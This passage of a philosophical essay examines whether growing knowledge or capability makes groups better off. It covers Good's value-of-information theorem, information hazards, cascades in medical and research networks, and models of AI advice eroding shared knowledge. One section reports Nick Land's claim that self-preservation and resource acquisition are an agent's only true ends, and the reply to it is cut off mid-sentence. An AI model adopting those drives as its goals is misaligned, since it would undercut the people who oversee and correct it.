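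However, countries with more education also tend to be richer, healthier, freer and less corrupt. Heylighen and Bernheim say it hardly matters which of these factors is treated as fundamental, since they tend to rise and fall together. That is reasonable if the question is whether life has improved, but it matters a great deal for the capability view, because peace or freedom might have caused most of the improvement. Within a single country, neither education nor IQ correlates with satisfaction, perhaps because educated people expect more. Heylighen and Bernheim also found no data on whether collective intelligence itself has risen. They treat low corruption as a partial sign of it, and corrupt countries are less happy, but low corruption reflects honesty at least as much as skill at solving problems. Their evidence counts heavily against the idea that growing knowledge generally makes life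 worse, but it is much weaker evidence that greater capability made life better.

Their companion paper, *Global Progress II*, does name growing knowledge as one of the causes of progress. It admits side effects such as overshooting and parasitism, but concludes that people can deal with the most pressing ones. The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* (2024) objects that the usual idea of progress leaves out or understates the size of the side effects. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Negative side-effects of Progressive Evolution* adds that change guided by knowledge produces far fewer errors than blind trial and error, but that these errors last much longer because natural selection doesn't weed them out. For example, chemists introduced leaded petrol in the 1920s to stop engines knocking, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

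### Land's claim that intelligence is an end in itself

The British philosopher Nick Land thinks intelligence is the only end, whereas the discussion so far has treated capability as a means. He starts from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's observation that almost any aim gives an agent reason to preserve itself, acquire resources, and become more efficient and creative. In a post that Pollack quotes at length in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land claims that these drives are the only real purposes, because nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating an instrumental one. If he is right, there is no higher aim by which to judge intelligence. Land is attacking the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) states in *The Superintelligent Will* as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

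Land makes a second argument in his essay *Will-to-Think*. He considers a case in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him vastly more intelligent but may change his values in ways he can't foresee. If Gandhi refuses, he must rely on something other than intelligence to judge what is right. But he can't defend his refusal without thinking, so Land concludes that refusing is self-defeating.

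Neither argument seems to me[]

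## The view that more information is improvement

According to the information view, a group improves when its knowledge improves. This differs from the capability view, since a hospital network can know exactly what is wrong with its patients and still be unable to treat them. Mathematicians have proved something close to the information view, which gives it unusual support.

### Good's theorem

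In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Utility is a number that represents how much the decision-maker wants an outcome, and expected utility is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, describes an earlier version that Frank Ramsey wrote in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

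Suppose a doctor must choose between two drugs. The new drug is worth 100 to the half of patients who have a particular gene and nothing to the rest. The standard drug is worth 60 to everyone. A free test shows conclusively whether a patient has the gene.

| | Has the gene | Lacks the gene | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Standard drug | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Better drug in each column | 100 | 60 | 80 |

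Without the test, the doctor has to pick one drug for everyone, and the best average she can get is 60. With it, she can pick the better drug in each column, which raises the average to 80, so the test is worth 20.

The general proof works the same way. P(e) is the probability of test result e, and EU(a | e) is the expected utility of act a given that result.

Choosing now: max over a of Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)

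Choosing after the test: Σ P(e) × [max over a of EU(a | e)]

Let a* be the act that is best now. a* is still available whatever the result, so the best act given that result is at least as good as a*. Summing over all the results therefore makes the second line at least as large as the first. It is larger if some possible result would make another act better than a*.

An imperfect test can help too. If the gene test is right 80% of the time, a positive result makes the new drug worth 80, and the doctor's average rises to 70. If it is right only 55% of the time, a positive result makes the new drug worth 55, so she prescribes the standard drug regardless. The test is then useless, but it does no harm. Leonard Savage, whose decision theory Good used, thought this almost obvious because "the person is free to ignore the observation", a remark Wheeler quotes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*.

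The theorem is about expected results, so a test can still mislead the doctor about a particular patient. Success is also defined as the decision-maker's own utility, so the theorem shows only that information, like capability, helps people get whatever they want.

### Where the theorem fails

The theorem assumes that gathering information does not change the options or their results. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and is sure it is dry because he has already lit it. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* adds the example of a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography, but would prefer the biography after finding out who the villain is. These cases do little to weaken the theorem, because information is not really free if getting it burns the match or spoils the novel.

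Cases involving predictors are harder. In Newcomb's problem, one box visibly contains $1,000. A good predictor put $1 million in a second, closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. Evidential decision theory, which rates an act by the outcomes it is evidence for, recommends taking only the closed box. Suppose you may look inside first, and the predictor is just as accurate about people who look. Whatever you see, you will then want to take both boxes, so looking is a sign that the closed box is empty. The theory therefore recommends not looking.

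Skyrms argues that the theorem still holds under causal decision theory, which rates an act by its effects. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* disagrees. In its example, a predictor has put $1 in a black box if she expected you to check the window for rain, and $2 in a white box if she did not. You think the two cases equally likely. If you don't check, you take the white box and can expect $1. If you do check, you become confident that she expected you to, so you take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by your original estimate. Hospitals rarely face such predictors, but a later example shows people reacting to what a hospital looks up.

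Good assumed that people have an exact probability for everything. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, consider someone whose beliefs are imprecise. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The chance of black is exactly one half, so the bet has an expected value of 1.

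If you first learn which urn the coin selected, you no longer have an exact probability. That urn may hold no black marbles or ten, so the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. A cautious person who judges each option by its lowest expected value will decline the bet and get nothing. Before the toss, she would pay any amount less than 1 to avoid learning which urn the coin selects.

This depends on the cautious rule. Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which allows an option unless some other option does better on every probability the person takes seriously. They prove that this rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, though it sometimes permits them to.

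**Caring about certainty.** Good also assumed that people maximise expected utility. *Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, considers people who don't, using the example of a lottery with 100 tickets and prizes in millions of dollars.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer the first gamble to the second, but prefer the fourth to the third, often because the fourth guarantees a million. This combination of preferences violates expected utility theory. Within each pair, tickets 12–100 pay the same in both gambles, so by the theory's independence axiom they should not affect the choice.

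Suppose such a person can find out whether the winning ticket is 11 or lower before she chooses. If it is above 11, it doesn't matter what she picks. If it is 11 or lower, the first and third gambles become identical, and so do the second and fourth, so she can no longer prefer the first to the second and also the fourth to the third. In at least one of the two choices, then, this news would leave her willing to take a gamble she now rejects, which gives her a reason not to find out before making that choice.

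Some philosophers conclude that her preferences are irrational. Ahmed and Salow do not take a side, but they point out that partial evidence can lead people away from the truth as well as towards it, and a risk-averse person may care about that more than expected utility theory allows.

**Inexact observation.** Ahmed and Salow also question the assumption that an observation reveals exactly which of several non-overlapping possibilities is true. They describe an unmarked clock with a hand that can point in 60 directions. A glance is accurate only to within one position, so if the hand is at 53, you learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. You can buy a bet that the hand's position is odd or a bet that it is even. Each costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Before looking, you value each bet at 50 cents and buy neither. After a glance at 53, two of the three remaining positions are even, so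 you buy the bet on even and lose. The same thing happens wherever the hand is, with odd and even swapped when its position is even, so if you know this in advance, you should not look.

One might object that anyone who knows the hand is at 52, 53 or 54 can work out that it is at 53, because only that position gives that evidence. Ahmed and Salow reply that you cannot tell exactly what your evidence is. If you could, a glance would give you more precision than your eyesight allows. They claim only to have shown that Good's theorem relies on a disputed account of perception, not to have settled the dispute. Even if they are right, their example depends on neighbouring positions calling for opposite bets, whereas a nurse who misreads a temperature by a tenth of a degree will usually give the same treatment.

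**Doubt about oneself.** The exception that matters most in practice comes from Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information*. Good's proof requires people to be certain that they will respond rationally to what they learn. In Neth's example, a fair coin will be tossed twice, and Ann may bet on the second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong. She should decline, because she would lose 50 cents on average. Watching the first toss can't help her, but she thinks there is some chance, ε, that she would then commit the gambler's fallacy and bet on the other side because it is "due". By her own estimate, watching costs her ε/2 dollars on average.

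Even relevant information may not be worth having. In a second version, Ann doesn't know whether the coin is biased, so she learns something useful from the first toss. She gains a third of a dollar on average if she responds well, but loses $2 if she overreacts and makes a much riskier bet. She should refuse to watch it if her chance of overreacting is more than 1 in 7.

Neth thinks this explains why people sometimes sensibly avoid medical tests. If a marker in someone's blood rises slightly but stays within the normal range, the patient may mistake random variation for a worrying trend and ask for more tests. The surgeons who removed harmless tumours similarly gave too much weight to accurate scans.

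### Repairing the theorem

Ahmed and Salow suggest a weaker principle that avoids their own counterexamples. It says that rational people make their acts depend on the true answer to a question whenever they can do so without giving anything up. They can do this without learning the answer. For example, a doctor could program a dispensing machine to read the gene test and choose the drug, without seeing the result herself. She can't expect to do worse this way than by choosing the drug now, because she could program the machine to give everyone the standard drug.

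In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye proposes that more evidence is better for someone who is certain to follow the plan that looked best beforehand. Better evidence makes more plans possible. Someone with a 90% reliable weather forecast can imitate an 80% reliable one by following the forecast seven times in eight and doing the opposite otherwise, but nobody can turn the 80% forecast into the 90% one.

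Ye's condition is hard for individuals to meet, because they often abandon their plans, but institutions have ways to meet it. A hospital can decide before it scans anyone how large a tumour must be to justify surgery, and require a second opinion for any exception. If doctors keep to the rule, the scans are much less likely to do harm. For a single decision-maker, then, the information view requires only that the information be free or cheap and that the person or institution be able to use it well.

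### When other people learn too

Those conditions are not enough for a society. Good's proof works because every option available before the test is still available afterwards, with the same prospects. This can fail when other people learn something, because they may change what they do. A person who ignores an observation cannot make everyone else ignore it too. Neth notes that Good recognised in 1974 that his argument doesn't apply to deciding whether somebody else should learn something.

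Wheeler gives an example from game theory in which information leaves both players worse off. While neither knows a certain fact about the world, they cooperate and get 2 each. If the second player learns the fact, she can see which move would give her 3 and her partner nothing. He knows that she has learned it, so he protects himself with a move that guarantees him 1, and she gets at most 1.5.

In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, the economist Hirshleifer (1971) compares what information is worth to one person with what it is worth to a community. In his example, next year has a 60% chance of being good, in which case everyone will have 200 units of corn. If it is bad, everyone will have 80. People can trade claims that pay corn only in a good year or only in a bad one, but they cannot grow more. If one person secretly learns which kind of year is coming, he can sell the claims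 that won't pay and buy more of those that will. This raises his expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone learns it at once, prices change immediately and nobody can profit from trading. Everyone ends up with the corn they would have had anyway, and expected utility stays at 9.54.

Hirshleifer concludes that advance knowledge is worthless to this community, even though each member would pay a lot to have it first. People may therefore waste effort racing to find out what everyone will soon know. But if people can also produce corn, by giving up some now to get more in one kind of year, the community gains from a public forecast because everyone then knows which kind to invest for.

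Public information can also make people worse off. Suppose one of two farmers, each equally likely, will harvest 100 units of corn and the other will harvest nothing. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of units they get. If they agree in advance to share the harvest equally, each is certain to get 50 units, with a utility of about 7.07. But if an accurate public forecast arrives before they sign, the farmer who will have the harvest has no reason to share it. Before the forecast, each farmer therefore has an even chance of getting 100 units (a utility of 10) or nothing (a utility of 0), which lowers expected utility to 5.

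The forecast is true, free and available to both farmers, and it destroys no corn. Its only effect is to make insurance impossible, so both farmers would pay to prevent the forecast. It would do no harm if it came after they had signed an insurance contract. It could also make up for the loss by helping them grow more, but the harvest would have to double to 200 units, since half the square root of 200 is about 7.07.

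Health insurance can face the same problem. If a test showed everyone who would get an expensive disease, people who tested negative would have little reason to share the cost with people who tested positive. The test might still be worth having if early treatment saved enough lives. A law that stopped insurers from using the results could preserve some of the sharing, though healthy people might then buy less insurance. Whether the information is an improvement therefore depends on the available treatments and the insurance rules.

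### Information hazards

Nobody intends the forecast to harm the farmers, but true information can also help people who do intend harm. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is one example. Sometimes a general idea is enough, because a capable person can work out the details. Even drawing attention to published facts can help an attacker decide which weapon to pursue.

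Bostrom also describes cases in which people harm themselves by learning. In a game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A blindfolded driver may win because his opponent can't rely on him to swerve at the last moment. Military research can also backfire if a country that is already far ahead invents a weapon that its enemies then copy, making wars more destructive for everyone.

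We already accept many limits on information. Courts keep some facts from juries, and journals often hide authors' names from reviewers. Medical researchers who want to measure the placebo effect keep patients from knowing whether they are getting the real drug. This last case counts a little against the view that every member of a group should know as much as possible, because the researchers can learn only if the patients don't know which treatment they are getting.

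Bostrom's list of hazards refutes the claim that more information is always an improvement. It doesn't show that spreading knowledge usually does harm, because he doesn't estimate how common these hazards are or weigh them against the benefits of information. The list also suggests that the kind of information matters more than the amount. A hospital network that publishes a better treatment for pneumonia helps almost everyone, but it may cause a disaster if it publishes instructions for making a pathogen more contagious.

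### Access, knowledge and understanding

People who say that a society has more information may mean only that its members have access to more. A hospital network that links its records may give its doctors access to millions of them. But if a patient's allergy is recorded on page 40 of a file that nobody opens, the network has the information and the doctor still doesn't know it, and the patient may die. Access makes knowledge possible, but whether the knowledge reaches the people who need it depends on how the group communicates, and a group can communicate badly even when its members are well informed.

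Understanding goes further than knowledge because it involves seeing how facts depend on one another, which lets people answer questions that no record covers. For example, two doctors may both know that a pair of drugs is dangerous together, but only one understands that the first drug blocks the enzyme that breaks down the second. Only that doctor can work out what to do about a third drug that depends on the same enzyme.

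Good's theorem doesn't easily capture this difference. As Wheeler notes, standard decision theory assumes that people already know everything that follows logically from what they know. Savage worried about this, since his theory implies that someone betting on a remote digit of π should already know the digit. Skyrms extends the theorem to people who learn by thinking, provided that they trust the process, meaning that their current probability for a claim matches the average of the probabilities they expect to have afterwards. Ulysses fails this condition, because he thinks the rocks are dangerous but expects the sirens' song to convince him that they aren't. The extension shows that working something out can be valuable, but it still measures that value by how much decisions improve.

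### The puzzle of trivial truths

The information view also needs a way to measure how much a group knows. The simplest is to count truths, but then memorising a phone book with a million entries would be greater progress than discovering that germs cause disease. Counting also doesn't give a definite answer, because one truth implies countless others. If a patient's temperature is 37 degrees, it is also true that it isn't 38, it isn't 39, and so on.

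Measuring information in bits gives a definite number, but it favors the phone book even more. Each random ten-digit number takes about 33 bits to record, so a million of them take about 33 million bits, while a short statement of the germ theory takes a few hundred. The phone book takes so many bits because its numbers lack the patterns that people usually hope to discover.

A defender could count explanatory truths for more, since germ theory explains many facts and a phone number explains almost none. This fits the idea that understanding is better than a collection of facts. But a theory that explains exactly how the dust in one attic is arranged could still be trivial, so it also matters what a theory explains and why anyone cares.

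Another measure, based on Good's theorem, is how much a truth improves decisions. The gene test was worth 20 because it changed which drug the doctor gave to half her patients. A phone book is worth something to a person with calls to make, but memorising all of it adds very little. This measure gives sensible answers, but they depend on which decisions people face and what they want, so the information view becomes part of the capability view.

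Ye's comparison of forecasts doesn't require choosing aims. One source is more informative than another if adding random noise to the first can reproduce the second, but not the other way round. This is a partial order, like the ranking that placed one hospital network above another only if it was at least as good at every task. It ranks a good forecast above a worse one, but it can't compare a phone book with a medical textbook, because neither is a noisy version of the other. Someone also has to choose a subject, because sources can be ranked only relative to one.

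The defensible version of this view is that knowledge relevant to a group's decisions usually helps it achieve its aims, if the group can use it well and its spread doesn't undermine useful agreements or help people do harm. Someone who values understanding for its own sake can add that a society that understands more is better in one respect, even if nobody uses the knowledge. That is plausible for germ theory but hard to believe for the contents of a phone book, so this claim also needs an account of which truths are worth understanding.

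## When better-informed members make a less knowledgeable group

The hospital network doesn't necessarily know more when every doctor in it becomes better informed. Members can learn things that make each of them more accurate while the group ends up knowing less than it could have, either because they agree too soon or because they stop adding to what everyone shares. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, since it covers a single decision-maker.

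### Agreeing too early

The jury theorem's 101 radiologists, each right 60% of the time, reach the right verdict about 98% of the time because they vote independently. Suppose instead that they speak one at a time, and each says what seems most likely given her own reading and the verdicts before hers. If the first two say "tumour", the third should say "tumour" even if her own reading points the other way, because two readings outweigh one. The fourth knows that the third would have said "tumour" regardless, so he learns nothing from her verdict. He is in the same position as she was and should also say "tumour", as should everyone after him.

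Economists call this an information cascade. If a radiologist whose evidence is evenly balanced goes with her own reading, the cascade settles on the right answer about 69% of the time (0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²)). Listening raises nearly every radiologist's accuracy from 60% to about 69%. But it lowers the majority verdict's accuracy from 98% to about 69%, because radiologists who join the cascade don't report their own readings, which could have corrected a mistake.

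In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), an overview of research on how communication affects belief, Kevin Zollman stresses that a cascade can happen even when everyone reasons well. He compares cascades to a public goods problem, since a person who spoke only from her own evidence would help everyone after her but be somewhat less accurate herself. In laboratory versions, groups also fail to use all the information their members have, although some people ignore what they hear, which helps the people after them.

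Cascades hide evidence, but sharing evidence as well as conclusions may not solve the problem, as Zollman showed in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). He imagines four medical researchers who know the old treatment well and are unsure whether a new one is better. Each uses the treatment she thinks is better, and only trials of the new treatment provide new information. Two of the researchers, C and D, think the new treatment is probably better, so they try it. It is better, but each gets a slightly discouraging result, which has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse.

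| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better | After seeing only her own results | After seeing everyone's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

Each bad result multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by two thirds. If the researchers share their results, all four beliefs fall below one half, so all four use the old treatment from then on. No new evidence arrives, and they never discover their mistake, even though all four responded correctly to the evidence they had. If they keep their results to themselves, D still favours the new treatment and runs another trial, which may correct the mistake. The chance that both C and D get a bad result is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

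Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model by the economists Bala and Goyal. He compared three networks. In a cycle, each researcher sees only the results of the two people next to her. A wheel is a cycle plus one person linked to everyone. In a complete network, everyone sees everything. The researchers start with random beliefs, choose a treatment, see results, update by Bayes' rule and choose again. A run ends when they have all gone back to the old treatment or are all more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

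In 10,000 runs for each network and size, the cycle found the better treatment most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The complete network was the fastest and the cycle the slowest. When Zollman tested every possible network of three to six people, those with fewer links were generally slower but more reliable. He attributed the difference to how widely unlucky results spread. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed treatment in the complete six-person network as in the most reliable one. When only one person was still using the new treatment, the complete network was also almost three times as likely to have nobody using it in the next round.

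The trade-off applies only when the new treatment is better. When the old one is better, every network eventually settles on it, and the links affect only how long that takes.

### How often fewer links help

In Zollman's model, the old treatment worked for 50% of patients and the new one for 50.1%, and each researcher treated 1,000 patients a round. By the usual standards for clinical trials, telling a success rate of 50.1% from a known rate of 50% would take about two million patients.

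*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeats the simulations with different parameter values. The cycle's advantage over the complete network, which the paper calls the "Zollman effect", appeared only in a small range of cases, where there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time and the treatments are nearly equal. Otherwise the missing links slow everybody down and bring no benefit.

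In an earlier draft with the same title, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) found that with six researchers and 1,000 patients each, the effect shrinks to about 2 percentage points if the new treatment works for 51% of patients, and is effectively zero from 53% upwards. They also found that with 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network is right 99.12% of the time and the cycle 100%, but the complete network takes 20 rounds on average and the cycle 1,977.

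The draft calls cutting communication a "robustly poor recommendation". The published version is milder and treats the model as a story about what could happen in a real community, and so as a reason to investigate. Both versions point out better ways to avoid the error. A community can recruit more researchers or run bigger trials. It can also address the cause directly by getting some people to keep testing the treatment they doubt. In a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, people sometimes try the option they think is worse, and if they do this often enough, the complete network does better than the cycle.

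This criticism greatly reduces the practical importance of the effect. When two treatments differ by one success in a thousand, choosing the wrong one also does little harm to each patient. Still, research communities spend much of their time on questions where good evidence is scarce, and they can't know beforehand how large a difference they are looking for.

In his 2025 overview, Zollman accepts that variety helps only on difficult problems, and says there is no general answer to whether more connections are good or bad. He also notes that exploration is a public good. A doctor who tries a treatment she doubts bears the risk, but everyone learns from the result, so people left to themselves may explore too little.

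Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, tested a similar idea on 180 data scientists with training in statistics. They ran eight trials, each with two groups working on the same problem from the same starting points. Seven trials used groups of 10 and the other used groups of 20. Participants chose which variables to include in a predictive model. In one trial, they predicted a company's weekly sales from some combination of 14 variables, which allows 16,384 possible models.

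In each of 15 rounds, a participant could add or remove one variable, or copy someone else's whole model. In the dense groups, everyone was linked to everyone else and saw the top four models in the group. In the sparse groups, each person saw the models of four fixed neighbours. Everyone therefore saw the same number of models, but a good model could reach the whole dense group at once.

After the first round, the average model in the dense groups was 69% better than in the sparse groups. By the last round, the sparse groups were ahead in all eight trials, on both the average model and the best one. If the networks made no difference, the chance of one kind winning all eight would be 1 in 128. The sparse groups' best models were 20% better on average. They found the best possible model in four trials, and the dense groups never did.

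People in the dense and sparse groups spent the same share of their turns exploring. But 64% of the people in the dense groups copied the best available model in the first round, so they then explored from the same starting model. The sparse groups tried 36% more distinct models than the dense groups.

The experiment had conditions in which theory predicts that sparse networks will do better. People could explore only one small step at a time, and the software undid any change that made their model worse, so they couldn't accept a temporary loss to reach something better, as real researchers sometimes do. Earlier experiments with other rules had mixed results, including one by Mason and Watts in which dense networks did better. Brackbill and Centola's result is good evidence that early agreement can make real people do worse on hard problems, but it doesn't establish how many links a hospital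 network should have.

### A shrinking common stock

In these cases people gather evidence but share too much of it too soon, whereas in the second mechanism they stop producing it. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how this might happen when AI gives people personal advice.

A doctor who works hard on a puzzling case learns about her patient and also a little about the disease, which her colleagues can use later. Her reward comes only from treating the patient, and her contribution to medicine is too small to affect her, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work. If an AI gives her good advice about the patient, she has less reason to work hard on the case, so she contributes less to medicine.

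In slightly simplified notation, the model is:

Payoff = a × G(X) + b × G(X) × G(Y) − e^α / α

Y = Y₀ + λe + τ

1 / X(next) = 1 / (X + kIe) + s

X is the precision of general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and Y is the precision of what the doctor knows about this patient. Precision is one divided by the variance, so higher precision means a more exact estimate. G turns precision into the chance that an estimate is close enough to be useful. The doctor chooses her effort, e, and α determines how quickly the burden of extra effort rises. Y₀ is what she initially knows about the patient, and τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice. I is the number of people who pool what they learn, and s is how much the world changes each period, making old knowledge less accurate. The other letters are constants.

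In the first line, G(X) multiplies G(Y), so facts about the patient are useless to a doctor with no general knowledge, and effort is more valuable to a doctor with a lot of it. The second line adds effort and advice, so each makes the other less necessary. The third line updates the common stock of knowledge, which grows with effort and decays as the world changes.

Some made-up numbers show how the stock can run down. Suppose X is 4, the doctors' combined effort adds 1 each period, and s is 0.05. X rises to 5, which is a variance of 0.2. The change in the world then adds s, which raises the variance to 0.25 and brings X back to 4. If AI advice halves the doctors' effort, X falls to about 3.7 after one period and eventually to about 2.9. X would fall further than that, because a smaller stock makes effort less worthwhile, so the next doctors do even less.

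### When the stock collapses

How far the stock falls depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. In the model, this is the elasticity of effort, which equals 1/(α − 1). The critical elasticity is 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward for effort cuts effort by about a third.

The number 4 comes from the case where the stock is already tiny. If the stock then halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, the effort people choose falls only to a half, which is more than enough, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, and the stock keeps shrinking towards zero.

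Below an elasticity of 4, any society that starts with some general knowledge ends up at the same stable level, which is lower when advice is more accurate. Above 4, a society keeps a fairly large stock of general knowledge if it starts above a tipping point, and loses all of it if it starts below. More accurate advice raises the tipping point. Once the advice passes a certain accuracy, every society ends up with no general knowledge, however much it had at first. This change is sudden, so a society could see only a modest decline until shortly before the collapse.

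**Why welfare rises and then falls.** Better advice has a direct benefit, because doctors make fewer mistakes about their patients. This benefit shrinks as the advice improves, since there are fewer mistakes left to prevent. The indirect cost is the loss of general knowledge, and each further loss does more damage when little is left. Under a mild technical condition, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that long-run welfare has a single peak at some finite accuracy. Up to that point better advice helps, and beyond it better advice does harm. (The peak can be at zero, in which case even the first improvement does harm in the long run.)

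They suggest that a regulator could deliberately make the advice less precise. If the stock had already fallen too low, the regulator would block all personal advice until people had rebuilt it, and then allow advice up to the best level of precision.

In the model, welfare always rises when more people pool what they learn (a larger I), because the same effort adds more to the common stock of knowledge. A larger stock also makes effort more worthwhile, so people work harder and add still more, and the tipping point falls. But once pooling is very extensive, each tenfold increase adds only a fixed amount to the accuracy at which collapse becomes certain.

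This seems to contradict Zollman's model, in which researchers did better when they pooled less information. The two models differ in how pooling affects later research. In Zollman's model, a shared run of bad luck makes everybody stop testing the new treatment. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, effort always produces useful evidence about the common stock, whatever people currently believe, so nobody can drop a line of inquiry too early. Pooling is therefore safest when people will keep investigating different possibilities after hearing from one another.

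What people learn also depends on how their beliefs are pooled. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study an AI that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data improves learning across a wide range of conditions. Separate systems trained on local or specialised data do reliably improve learning, and replacing them with one global system worsens it on at least one subject.

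### Doubts about the model

The doctors in the model are all identical, and each generation works for a single period. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that generations overlap in real societies. Older experts often teach, edit and correct for reasons unrelated to solving today's case, so AI advice does not weaken their motive. She compares them to grandmothers, who help raise children after their own childbearing years. Even a few such people would add something to the common stock of knowledge each period, so it could no longer settle at zero.

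Robbins is right that steady contributors keep the stock of knowledge from falling to zero, and Acemoglu and colleagues prove a very similar result. When they add a steady supply of general knowledge produced by AI, the lowest possible stock becomes positive. But that stock still falls as advice becomes more accurate, so the loss may be large even with steady contributors. Today's senior doctors also learned by working through hard cases when they were young. If young doctors stop doing that, there will be fewer experts to play the grandmother's part in thirty years.

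*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) raises several other objections. The most important is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, which determines whether a tipping point is possible. It probably varies a lot between occupations. Doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect and can be held liable for mistakes, so they may keep learning even when advice is good, while someone fixing a spreadsheet may not.

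They also object that the basic model lets AI use general knowledge without producing any. AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, has added a great deal to biologists' shared knowledge. If AI's contribution grows as its advice improves, it could outweigh the lost human effort, and shared knowledge could grow. AI might also help people contribute more with the same effort, for example by helping a doctor turn an odd case into a published report.

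Kallel and El Louadi also doubt that any government could get companies to make their products worse, and they prefer better pooling of knowledge. They point out that people have feared for human knowledge since Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. That history is a reason to treat new alarms cautiously, although AI, unlike writing, can do people's reasoning as well as store their conclusions.

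The assumption that advice is worthless without general knowledge is also open to doubt. A patient can benefit from the right drug even if neither she nor her doctor knows why it works. If an AI can choose the drug and keep its own general knowledge up to date, people may understand less without their health suffering. The model applies best where someone has to interpret the advice, notice when it is wrong, or deal with a disease that is new to the AI.

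Some evidence supports the first steps of the mechanism. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues of Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer website for programmers. In the six months after ChatGPT appeared, activity on the site fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms. A programmer who asks a chatbot privately leaves no public answer for others who later have the same problem. But some of the discussion may have moved to places that researchers can't see, and programmers may have used the time they saved to produce other knowledge. No study has observed the whole process, in which a smaller stock of shared knowledge eventually makes people's decisions worse.

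### Better answers and less variety

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) also measured both individual and collective results in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*. They asked people to write short stories and to suggest hypotheses about odd events, such as stars disappearing one by one. They measured variety by how much two randomly chosen answers differed in meaning, and asked other people to rate the quality of each answer.

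When people worked alone, one suggested that a cloud was blocking the stars, another that aliens were draining their energy, and another that the world was an illusion whose artist was erasing them. Three answers from an AI model all involved dark matter drifting across the galaxy. Each of the model's answers is reasonable, but a group with all three has little more to investigate than a group with one.

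In one part of the study, participants could accept or decline the AI's help in suggesting hypotheses. Each condition had about 50 people, and the last three columns compare all of them, including those who declined, with people who had no AI.

| What the AI offered | Accepted | Quality | Time spent | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A complete answer | 50% | +24% | −40% | −16% |
| A draft to edit | 53% | +3% | −21% | −6% |
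| Ideas only | 67% | −5% | −12% | +5% |

Individual and collective results conflict most clearly for the complete answers. People who took them saved time and raised the average quality, but the group's answers became more alike. The smaller differences in the other rows could easily be chance, though having people write the final answer themselves does seem to help. In the main study, variety also held up better in most conditions when the AI's contributions came from five different models playing a range of characters.

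The loss of variety is easy to underestimate at first. Average quality changes in proportion to the number of people who use the AI, but variety depends on pairs of answers. The share of pairs in which both answers come from the AI is only a quarter when half the people copy it, but rises to all pairs when everyone does. A few users can even increase variety by adding a kind of answer that nobody else would have given.

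A group can give more varied answers without knowing more, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether the more varied groups later discovered more. The experiment with data scientists gives some reason to expect that they would on hard problems. On an easy problem, where the first good answer is also the best one, a group loses little if everyone gives that answer.

### What members' scores leave out

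An inspector who wanted to know whether the hospital network had become more knowledgeable might test its doctors every year and average their scores. In a cascade, the average would rise as the network's verdict became less reliable. In the other cases, the members' scores would eventually fall too, but the inspector would learn of the problem late. After one round, for example, the data scientists in the dense groups looked far better than those in the sparse groups. The first doctors to use very accurate advice would also do better than their predecessors, but later doctors would be worse off because they would inherit less general knowledge.

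The inspector would do better to examine the network directly. She could count how many explanations the doctors are still testing for a puzzling disease, check whether they write up unusual cases where others can find them, and see how well the network handles a disease new to everyone. For most everyday questions, better-informed doctors probably make a better-informed network, so their scores are still useful evidence.

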